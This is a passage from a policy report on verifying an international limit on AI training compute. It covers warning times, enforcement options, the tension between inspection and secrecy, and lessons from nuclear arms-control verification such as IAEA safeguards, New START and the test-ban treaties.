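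Requiring approval doesn't stop an owner who never asks for it. A company with 100,000 H100s serving customers could switch them to training in the morning and finish by evening. Inspectors would need a physical obstacle already in place, such as the bandwidth limits described earlier. Scher and colleagues would also require owners to turn off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Chip licences would have to expire sooner on larger clusters, because a weekly licence for 100,000 H100s would cover 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 24 times the ceiling.

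A parameter limit can give earlier warning than a compute limit, because an oversized model breaks it from the first step of training. An inspector who counted the parameters in a copy saved on the first day would have four weeks to stop the 29-day run. A run breaks a compute limit only when its total passes the ceiling, so inspectors must either know the developer's plan or be ready to stop the chips at the right moment. But a parameter count gives no warning if it is done after training, and even an early count can't show that a developer intends to train a small model for too long.

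Stopping a run late may not achieve much. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that the 91-billion-parameter model's loss falls only from 1.979 after half of its training data to 1.960 after all of it. A developer who had copied the half-trained weights could also finish training elsewhere, so inspectors would have to secure the saved copies as well as the chips.

| Response | While training continues | Once the weights exist |
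|---|---|---|
| Pause order or power cut | Stops the run | Stops further training there, but copies can run elsewhere |
| Inspection | Can secure the chips and saved copies | Can measure and test the model, but can't rule out another copy |
| Seizing chips | Prevents completion | Makes large-scale use harder |
| Sanctions | May persuade a government to stop | Punish the violator and may deter the next one |

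In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what AI treaties can learn from arms control, Daley (2026) argues that finding a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and graduated penalties such as closer inspection or the loss of market access. Late detection still has some value, because a government that expects to be caught may decide not to cheat, and the other parties can at least prepare for a rival that has the model.

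### What could the parties do about a violation?

If the draft treaty's council decides that a country has broken the rules, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. These are meant as a last resort, so except in emergencies, governments would first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A government that used force would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and state when it would stop. It could not use the treaty as a pretext for seizing territory or replacing another country's government.

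The council would have trouble acting against its own members, because it would begin with only the United States and China and would need consensus to order a challenge inspection or find a violation. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. American and Chinese inspectors would still be present at declared facilities, but not at a suspected secret one. If one country cheated and used its veto, the other could only rely on its own intelligence, impose its own sanctions, or attack a nuclear power, which the treaty would permit.

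The draft also permits force against countries that never joined, and any party with "credible evidence" could act before the council had reviewed the case. Scher and colleagues base this permission on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether it allows pre-emptive strikes. The draft assumes that anyone who develops AI in breach of its training limits is trying to build superintelligence, even a company that trains an ordinary translation model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A strike could come too late, because destroying the data centre wouldn't destroy a copy of the weights stored somewhere else.

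Scher and colleagues reply that states will use force against a grave enough threat whatever a treaty says, and that clear rules would strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely. This argument is reasonable, but the rules limit force only if governments agree on what counts as credible evidence. The parties also promise not to retaliate against a justified strike. A major power seems unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on its territory, particularly if it believed it had done nothing wrong.

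They also consider the objection that their treaty leaves too many chips in existence. A government that openly abandoned the agreement could start training at once on chips it already owned. If the parties had dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, giving others far longer to respond. The draft lets countries keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and it allows the council to limit how many new ones factories make each year. The treaty therefore depends heavily on enforcement, since 100,000 declared chips need only seven hours to reach the training limit, even if inspectors are monitoring them.

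Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a more basic objection to AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article from the American think tank the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue that China favours such agreements because it intends to cheat. American courts would make American companies obey, they say, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own companies did not. This is a strong argument against relying on each country to police itself. But inspection schemes already assume that governments will cheat, so the objection defeats a verified treaty only if inspectors would fail to catch them.

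### What do advance checks cost?

Waiting for approval would delay permitted training. A week's wait adds about a quarter to the length of a 29-day run, but it is 24 times as long as a seven-hour run. Developers could plan around some of the delay and use their chips for other work while they waited. Under the draft treaty, they would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and get the technical body's approval for the move. Inspectors would agree in advance on a set of small changes that a developer could make during training, but an unexpected problem might require a change outside that set.

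False alarms can use up inspections and disrupt legitimate work. If 10,000 buildings in a country could plausibly hold a hidden cluster and a screening method wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 100 false leads, but the draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. At a declared data centre, a false alarm could force inspectors to switch off chips that customers depend on. Inspectors have days to investigate a strange reading from 1,000 chips but only hours with 100,000, so at the larger scale they would have to shut down a data centre on weaker evidence or risk letting the run finish.

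The checks would also give the inspecting body a lot of power. Its director could lower the FLOP thresholds immediately, for up to 30 days, if inaction posed a security risk. Every approved run above 10^22 FLOP would need the consent of both American and Chinese inspectors, even if a French or Indian company had planned it. Either government could delay a competitor's work and give caution as the reason. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people could use centralised chips and the tracking of researchers for authoritarian purposes. They think the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might have unrivalled power. They suggest shared control and narrowly defined authority as safeguards.

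Finally, the checks expose developers' secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work alongside laboratory staff, question them about their research and examine the equipment by hand. The draft treaty would limit this exposure by requiring that inspectors read code and data under supervision, that every access be recorded, and that no storage devices leave the building. But the technical body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments unfiltered, so a developer in a third country would have to trust both.

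The draft would allow less intrusive inspections of military and intelligence data centres. Governments would probably refuse to sign without this exception, but it would weaken the checks where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project.

### Would opening the weights expose less?

An audit after training can require a developer to show the finished model, which exposes different secrets from those exposed by compute checks, though some developers publish their weights anyway.

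| What others see | What a rival could learn | Can the owner limit the exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, power use and network traffic | How much computing power a country has, how reliable it is, and when laboratories run experiments | Partly, with less detailed or less frequent reports |
| Training code and data | Methods it could use in its own models | Partly, with supervised access |
| Weights inside a jointly secured room | The agreed test results | Yes, if the room is secure |
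| Published weights | The model itself, ready to run or modify | No, because nobody can recall the copies |

Publishing the weights lets a rival download the product of a month's training. It reveals much less about the data centre or what the developer will train next. A developer loses nothing by showing inspectors the weights of a model that is already public, such as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. If the model is secret, letting inspectors examine the weights in a secured room is clearly better than publishing them.

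An auditor can also learn only a limited amount from open weights. The parameters can be counted, but Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) points out that inspecting weights and code doesn't show whether a model will escalate a conflict or obey an order it was told to refuse. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise considers current interpretation methods inadequate for proving a model's inner workings to another party, and finds computing power more promising to verify.

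Under the draft treaty, developers would expose both their data centres and their weights, because the technical body could demand copies of a model during and after training. Other governments wouldn't gain access to the models, but they would have to trust the technical body's security.

### Why could better monitoring make agreement harder?

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the transparency needed to show compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in an arms race or a war. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better technology doesn't always help, because the information that shows compliance has other uses. Lamberth and Scharre note that states have sometimes managed to limit weapons despite this problem.

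How much an inspection exposes beyond what it is meant to check depends on the technology. Daley describes Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place and are fairly easy to recognise from outside. A fermenter might make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who went in to find out would see commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. AI data centres fall somewhere in between. They are big and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and military programmes.

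Daley argues that for AI, the familiar problems of cheating and spying make each other worse. Suppose the United States wants hourly readings from a Chinese data centre. China worries that the readings will show when its laboratories run experiments, so it offers monthly totals. Opponents in Congress point out that 1,000 chips could finish a forbidden run before the monthly figure arrived. American negotiators then ask for daily readings and inspectors in the building, which gives China more reason to worry about spying.

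Improvements in AI would speed this up. A system that gets better at spotting forbidden training can also infer more about other things from the same data. Governments would have to consider what a rival might learn from stored records years later, with much better tools. More efficient training methods would also keep raising doubts about whether the agreed threshold was still meaningful.

The doubts would often be real, but politicians could still exploit them. No instrument can determine how small an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to find, or with what probability. Daley traces this problem to nuclear test-ban talks in 1963, when Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on the number of inspections. An opponent of an AI treaty could treat any conceivable way to cheat as proof that verification was impossible. Panda (2026), also drawing nuclear lessons for AI, argues in *Trust,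 but P(verify)* that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking.

If Daley is right, negotiations could fail even as monitoring improves, but nobody has yet negotiated an AI limit in enough detail to test this. The argument also makes the warning times above a bigger problem, because large clusters can break a limit within hours and so need the most frequent readings, which reveal the most about how a laboratory works. Hourly reporting produces 8,760 readings a year, compared with 12 for monthly reporting.

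### Declaring large runs instead of banning them

Daley bases his argument on a milder agreement than the draft treaty. The United States and China could train models of any size, but each would have to declare training runs above a certain size before starting them and let the other side monitor them. This would give each some protection against surprise, which could be worth having if both expected to keep developing AI and neither expected a short lead to last.

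A government would have less reason to cheat under this agreement, because hiding a run would gain it only secrecy. But inspectors would still have to look for undeclared runs and chips. The notice period would also have to start well before training. With 100,000 H100s, a declaration filed when training began would give the other side only seven hours before the run reached 10^24 FLOP.

A leading state might still refuse. If a large enough lead gives a country a lasting and decisive advantage, warning a rival would help it catch up or respond. Daley accepts that the country behind might welcome such a deal and the leader might have no reason to join, and he says verification can't create a shared interest in restraint.

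In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft treaty, Scher (2025) argues that winning the race would not be an advantage, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its makers along with everyone else, whereas nuclear weapons strengthen the country that has them. If leaders believed this, and also believed that their own developers couldn't solve the control problem first, being ahead would be no reason to refuse a limit. It would be harder to persuade a leading state of the second belief.

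### Can inspectors learn less and still know enough?

Some of the designs described earlier are meant to confirm compliance without revealing much else. They include the system in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* and the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. If these designs worked as intended, China could show that a run had stayed below the limit without handing over its code or a detailed record of its chips.

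This would weaken Daley's argument at its strongest point. He says the inspected country must be able to separate the evidence of compliance from its other secrets and check what inspectors collected and kept, a property he calls "filterability". He says researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but whether anyone could do this for large data centres against a hostile state remains conjecture.

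If a developer sends a yes-or-no certificate whenever a training run ends, the dates reveal how often it trains. Sending one every day, whether or not anything has run, would hide the timing. But a daily certificate would arrive too late to stop a cluster of 100,000 chips from breaking the limit, so the largest clusters would also need a physical block or an alarm that alerted inspectors only when someone broke the limit.

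Privacy-preserving checks on known chips also cannot detect hidden ones. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* predicts that this problem will need political solutions more than technical ones. Searching for a hidden data centre would mean using satellites, customs records and spies, and no cryptographic protocol can control what those reveal.

Daley proposes that experts from both sides jointly test verification systems before governments settle their positions, measuring what each system can detect, how much information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. A trusted panel would keep the sensitive methods secret but publish its conclusions with their margins of error. Panda also proposes an exchange between verification experts. Joint tests would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection each time a deal came close, though governments would still have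 to decide how much risk to accept.

### What have Washington and Beijing said about monitoring?

In the announcements from the September 2026 summit, neither the United States nor China committed to having its AI chips monitored. The texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* don't mention chip records, inspectors or advance notice of training runs. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) says the new AI dialogue and incident channel have no verification or enforcement mechanisms and are not arms control.

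American officials have sent mixed signals about openness. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent said it was important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to War on the Rocks. Trump was much less willing after the talks. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead of China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. "I'm not looking to open it up," he added. These remarks closely match Daley's account of why a leading state would refuse even to give warning.

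China's statement after the summit called for the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the AI dialogue was part of a wider eight-point consensus. This leaves open whether China would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres or devices that report on its chips.

Scher and colleagues would also begin with measures to build confidence and make AI development more transparent, then add restrictions as political support grew. The new incident channel could be one of those first measures if the two governments used it to announce large training runs as well as report accidents.

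## What do nuclear agreements teach about checking a compute limit?

Most proposals for an AI treaty borrow from nuclear arms control, where rival governments have checked on each other for more than 50 years. Nonproliferation treaties forbid most countries to make nuclear weapons. Missile treaties capped or banned certain weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, already had. Test bans restrict nuclear explosions. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, who later led the study of six verification layers, asked how well verification worked under each kind of treaty and what it would take to build something similar for AI chips.

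### How do inspectors keep track of uranium?

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. These checks, known as safeguards, focus on uranium and plutonium because getting enough weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment plants use centrifuges to raise that share to a few per cent for most reactors, or to about 90% for weapons.

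Each country reports how much material it has and where. Plant operators keep accounts rather like those of a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg should have 550 kg left. If inspectors measure 547 kg, someone may have taken 3 kg, or it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly off.

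The IAEA uses "significant quantities", its estimates of the amount of material needed for one bomb, to decide how much can go missing before it matters. It also sets deadlines intended to let inspectors notice a theft before anyone could turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
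| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 12 months |

Baker reports two criticisms of these numbers. A bomb may need only an eighth to a half of the material the IAEA assumes, and modern plants can enrich uranium much faster than plants could when the IAEA set its deadlines.

Inspectors count and weigh containers, take samples for laboratories, and use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has touched the material since the last visit. They make quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect whether a few have been emptied, and precise measurements of a random sample to detect whether a little has been taken from each. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detection, close to the target that Shavit chose for chips.

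#### Are chips more like uranium or centrifuges?

Baker would keep accounts of chips in much the same way, using the random serial-number checks described earlier. Owners would have to keep new chips on site for a minimum period, so they couldn't explain every missing chip by saying they had just shipped it. The IAEA has a similar rule for some deliveries of nuclear material.

Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they come in whole units, so if a register lists 10,000 chips, inspectors should find exactly 10,000. Chip-hours are harder to track, since inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of those chips' time over a year to rule out a training run at the lowest proposed ceiling. The owner could use 1,000 chips full-time for forbidden training or a tenth of every chip's time, so inspectors would need both rough checks of all the chips and precise checks of a few.

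Chips also resemble centrifuges in that both can do permitted or forbidden work. Training compute corresponds to the work of enrichment, and a model's weights correspond to the enriched uranium. Counting the machines is not enough if their owner already has partly processed material. Enriching uranium to 60% takes roughly 99% of the work needed to reach 90%. Similarly, a developer who starts from a model like DeepSeek-R1 needs far less new compute than one who starts from nothing. This is another reason to register existing models.

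The IAEA sets its deadlines by the type of material, but a treaty body would have to set them by the number of chips in one place, because larger clusters reach a limit sooner.

### Does the IAEA approve plants in advance?

Governments have to give the IAEA design information about their nuclear facilities, including floor plans. Inspectors compare the plans with the building during and after construction, using satellite images, measuring tools and sometimes equipment that can detect nearby underground rooms. They check that the layout doesn't make cheating easy, and they use the plans to decide where to put cameras and take measurements. The IAEA originally required this information 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Since the early 1990s, it has asked for the information as soon as a government decides to build.

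Baker would use the same method to look for hidden rooms in data centres and chip factories. Design information serves a similar purpose to the training plan that a developer would submit under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. With either document, inspectors know what to expect and can recognise a later departure from it.

But the IAEA doesn't license the plants whose plans it reviews. A country that supplies accurate plans and accepts safeguards can build the plant. Under the draft AI treaty, American or Chinese inspectors could refuse permission for a training run. The IAEA's practice is therefore a precedent for advance notice but not for advance approval.

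The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran comes closer, because it required Iran to get approval from the UN Security Council, acting mostly through a commission, for a wide range of nuclear-related purchases abroad. Baker describes this as the deal's one new monitoring mechanism. The requirement applied only to Iran, which was under heavy international pressure, so it is weak evidence about whether the United States or China would accept the same treatment.

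### What did the IAEA miss in Iraq?

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, which had been defeated, had come close to making nuclear weapons. Parts of the secret programme had operated in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting. The safeguards covered declared material at declared sites, and negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find any undeclared sites. They also thought that few countries could build a complete secret fuel cycle, and that governments wouldn't accept inspectors with the right to go almost anywhere.

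Baker found no case of a country trying to take a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead. A compute treaty with close monitoring of declared chips but no good way to find undeclared ones would likewise encourage countries to build secret data centers.

The IAEA began to use powers it already had, such as requiring design information earlier. In 1997 it adopted a model for a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it report more of their nuclear activities, including centrifuge manufacturing and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice, though a government that can't provide access may offer an alternative nearby.

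At these sites, inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory look for tiny particles of uranium. The IAEA used this method to find man-made uranium at three suspected sites in Iran. Inspectors can tolerate giving a day's notice because removing every particle from a building is hard. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Inspectors who reached an empty data centre might find signs of servers and cooling equipment, but they couldn't test surfaces to find out whether anyone had trained a forbidden model there.

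Even with these powers, the IAEA relies on others to tell it where to look. It has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four countries. In three of them, it started mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq, where the Security Council had given inspectors exceptional authority after the war. The IAEA can also take a long time to settle suspicions. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear material or activity in 60 of the 132 countries with both comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol.

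### What has happened to inspections in Iran?

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors return to them since, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). As of 19 November 2026, the IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. A second war began in February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News).

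Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60% at 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors don't know how much remains or where it is. Libnanews rightly adds that their inability to verify the material is not evidence that Iran has diverted it.

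A declaration is worth little if inspectors can't check it, as an enrichment plant at Isfahan shows. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared the plant in 2025 but has never let inspectors see it. They were due to visit on 13 June, the day after the declaration, but attacks on Iran prevented the visit. The IAEA still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

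Inspectors had a recent figure for the stock until the bombing started, so the accounting method itself did not fail. But verification depends on continued access, which a war can end suddenly. A gap in access would be harder to make up for with AI chips. Inspectors who return to Iran and find the uranium can weigh it again, but inspectors who lost access to 1,000 H100s for a month could recount every chip and still not know whether the owner had used them for a forbidden run.

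Iran's case also shows a problem with the strikes on data centres that the draft AI treaty would allow as a last resort. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but it left outsiders unsure what had happened to the uranium. A strike on a data centre would leave even more doubt, because copies of the weights might survive elsewhere.

### How did missile inspectors count weapons?

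The first American–Soviet missile agreements, in 1972, relied on each country's own satellites and other equipment because Moscow feared that inspectors would be spies. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, introduced inspectors. START, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range weapons, and New START replaced it in 2011.

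Under these treaties, each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors visited declared sites to check the list, mostly by counting and measuring. The detail made lies easier to expose. If Russia had reported only a national total, an American inspector would have needed to know about most of its bases to disprove it. Because Russia reported a figure for every base, one visit could be enough. A chip register that listed serial numbers by building would make lies easier to expose in the same way.

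New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without learning their design, because staff opened the front of the missile but put a soft cover over the warheads. The closest match for AI is the parameter-counting program described earlier, which releases only the total.

A parameter audit is therefore like counting finished missiles, but missile treaties could tolerate mistakes that an AI treaty might not. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Ten hidden ones would have added less than 1%, too few to change the military balance. But a treaty meant to prevent even one catastrophic model fails if inspectors miss one. Missiles also take years to develop and build, whereas anyone who has a trained model can duplicate it by copying a file.

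In the INF Treaty's one serious dispute, the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, about five years after Russia had started to develop it. By 2018, American officials reportedly thought that Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of these missiles, less than a fifteenth of the number of intermediate-range missiles the Soviet Union had before the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was good enough, because it probably found the violation before Russia gained a large advantage. Monitoring that took five years to find a violation would be useless against a training run that takes a month.

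#### Guards at the factory gate

The INF Treaty and START also placed permanent monitors outside a total of three missile assembly plants. Thirty inspectors lived near each plant and watched its perimeter around the clock but were not allowed inside. Any object large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through one of a few gates, where inspectors could measure, weigh or X-ray it. New START dropped the system, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

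Baker suggests similar monitoring at advanced chip factories to look for undeclared shipments. The idea suits an industry with so few plants, but the inspectors' job would be harder because chips are much smaller than missiles. The bare silicon for 1,000 H100s covers less than a square metre. Inspectors would have to search small packages, or follow the chips inside the plant as Koopmanschap and Barten propose.

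#### What does the end of New START show?

New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving the United States and Russia with no binding limits on their arsenals. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Russia had stopped inspections and data exchanges in 2023, though both countries said they were still observing the limits. President Trump called the treaty "grossly violated", but according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, the United States accused Russia only of breaking the inspection rules, never of exceeding the numerical limits.

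Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told the same outlet that US intelligence could tell on its own whether Russia was keeping its promises. That helps explain how the limits could outlast the inspections by about three years. Satellites can detect missile silos, but on present evidence they reliably detect data centres only above about 10,000 H100s. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP might therefore hold for a while during a break in inspections, but one of 10^24 probably wouldn't.

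New START also ended partly because it left out China. The American under secretary for arms control said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". China answered that its arsenal was too small for it to join. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised further dialogue but announced no agreement on limits.

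An American–Chinese AI treaty would face a similar problem with countries outside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, developers elsewhere would catch up with the two leaders in perhaps a couple of years. They propose attracting other countries with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

### Why did negotiators argue over three inspections or seven?

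In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions, but experts couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. As Daley recounts in War on the Rocks, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording.

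Science could not settle how many inspections to allow. Suppose that 50 tremors a year looked suspicious and one of them was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 6% chance of including the right one, and seven would have a 14% chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither three nor seven visits could guarantee finding the test. Each government was deciding how much doubt and how many foreign inspectors it could tolerate.

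The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground, where they were harder to detect. AI negotiators could make a similar compromise by capping training runs at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP and allowing smaller runs, which are harder to find, though this would permit many runs that MIRI wants to ban.

Test monitoring has since become very good. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set up a network of about 300 stations that monitor the ground, air and sea for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The treaty has never entered into force, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not. If it did, an on-site inspection would need the approval of 30 of the 51 members of its executive council, so no single member could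 block one, whereas under the draft AI treaty either the United States or China could.

AI has no equivalent of this network. An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the Earth that a seismometer in another country can detect. A training run uses electricity and produces heat, but so do many other things.

### What made the 150-kiloton limit hard to verify?

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 allowed underground weapon tests with yields of up to 150 kilotons, the energy released by exploding 150,000 tonnes of TNT. This treaty resembles a FLOP ceiling more than any other nuclear agreement does, because it permitted an activity up to a limit and each side had to estimate the size of the other's tests from indirect evidence.

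Experts estimated the yield from the explosion's seismic magnitude, using a formula of roughly this form:

magnitude = constant + 0.75 × log10(yield)

The constant depends on the rock. The ground beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs more seismic energy than that beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion of the same size produced a stronger signal from Kazakhstan. An analyst who used the Nevada constant would overestimate Soviet yields. If the constant was wrong by 0.3, the estimate would be about 2.5 times the true yield (10^(0.3/0.75) ≈ 2.5), and a legal 150-kiloton test would look like one of about 380 kilotons.

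The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit before either country had ratified the treaty. Baker notes that the two countries later resolved the concerns. In 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. Both governments ratified the treaty in 1990, with new rules for measuring large tests on site.

Uncertainty about utilisation causes a similar problem for a compute limit. Governments could reduce this uncertainty as the Americans and Soviets did, by measuring a known case together. Engineers from both sides could run the same training job at each other's data centres and record the time and power it took. This would give inspectors a baseline for honest work, though it wouldn't stop a developer from slowing a declared job to hide another.

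The 1974 negotiators also recognised that yields are hard to predict exactly, so they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. An AI treaty could make a similar allowance for a run that ended at 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP after a hardware failure, provided that developers couldn't use it routinely.

A limit on yield has an advantage over a limit on compute, because a 150-kiloton explosion is as destructive now as it was in 1974, while the same 10^24 FLOP produces more capable models as training methods improve.

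### Where do these comparisons come from?

Baker compares chip accounts with uranium accounts and adapts several nuclear inspection methods to chips. The rows below marked "illustrative" are not from his study and have less support.

| Nuclear practice | AI counterpart | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of uranium | Accounts of chips | Baker |
| Enrichment capacity | Computing capacity | Illustrative |
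| Checks of a plant's design | Checks for hidden rooms in data centres | Baker |
| Design information before operation | Advance approval of training runs | Illustrative |
| Monitors at missile factories | Monitors at chip factories | Baker |
| Counting finished missiles | Counting a finished model's parameters | Illustrative |
| Ceiling on explosive yield | Ceiling on FLOP | Illustrative |

### What did Baker conclude?

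Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying a treaty limit on AI training would be no worse than ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. His research covers only AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and he did it mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team.

| Problem | How nuclear treaties dealt with it | What AI would need |
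|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The superpowers disclosed the locations of their missile bases and covered warheads during inspections | Secure ways to check chips without revealing code or data |
| Cost | Governments paid for IAEA verification, which had a budget of about $150 million in 2022 | Affordable hardware checks and rules that cover only large-scale AI |
| Lack of precedent | The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered all nuclear facilities | A small first system with the authority to expand |

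His two main recommendations follow from the last column. Researchers should develop private, secure and affordable ways to verify what chips have done. Governments should set up an incomplete system early, with flexible powers, so that they can strengthen it quickly when they have the political will.

He also sketches how inspectors could track chips from factory to disposal, mostly using methods from nuclear inspections. They would monitor the factories' purchases and exits, put cameras in data centres and on transport, check serial numbers and watch the destruction of old chips. By his count, the system would have at least five layers of defence against large numbers of hidden chips, and three against tampering with declared ones. He offers it as evidence that verification is feasible, not as a policy proposal.

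He is encouraged partly by a good track record. The strongest system of each type had no known major failures when he wrote, although weaker predecessors did. But few governments are known to have seriously tried to cheat the strongest systems. A system that caught only half of all violations would still have a one-in-eight chance (0.5^3) of catching three out of three. Governments may also have kept some violations secret.

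Baker expects inspections to cost about the same as nuclear ones or less, but only if the treaty is limited to highly compute-intensive work in data centres. The draft treaty's registration limit of 16 H100s would bring in many more sites. Baker's first recommendation has mostly not been carried out, since the methods for checking chips without exposing secrets are still prototypes and designs.

### Would an "IAEA for AI" work?

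Al Ramiah and colleagues call the IAEA a vital role model in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They argue that its combination of inspections, cameras, sampling, satellite images and accounting makes cheating detectable in practice, and cite its discoveries in North Korea and Iran. The North Korean example is a good one, since the IAEA's first inspections there found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. The Iranian example is weaker, because intelligence agencies had tipped off the IAEA about the first secret sites.

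*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more sceptical. It points out that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and can't enforce anything by itself, and that an AI agency would have the same limits. The nuclear system also took decades to build and still has serious gaps. Haydn Belfield, who has written in favour of compute governance, accepts that comparable AI institutions might take "years or decades", which may be too slow.

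Iran shows how inspections depend on a country's consent. Its deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The IAEA can report a country to the Security Council, but governments must decide whether to act.

The IAEA is also an awkward model for a treaty whose main purpose is to restrain the strongest powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep nuclear weapons, and safeguards exist mainly to stop others from getting them. To make this more acceptable, the nuclear-weapon states volunteered to put their civilian plants under safeguards, but not their weapons. An AI treaty would have to cover the leading American and Chinese laboratories from the start. In that respect, the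 missile treaties are the better precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other.

Compute is easier to monitor than nuclear material in some ways and harder in others. The strongest point in favour of the comparison is that advanced chips come from a handful of factories, so a treaty body could track most new chips from the time they are made. Uranium mines and nuclear plants are more widely spread.

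Civilian use makes verification harder for AI chips than for nuclear material. Most reactors run on uranium that is unsuitable for weapons without further enrichment, and inspectors can measure its enrichment from a sample. An H100 used all month to answer customers' questions looks the same as one used to train a forbidden model. Inspectors therefore have to verify what the chip was used for, and Baker finds no obvious nuclear precedent for checking the use of software and hardware in this way.

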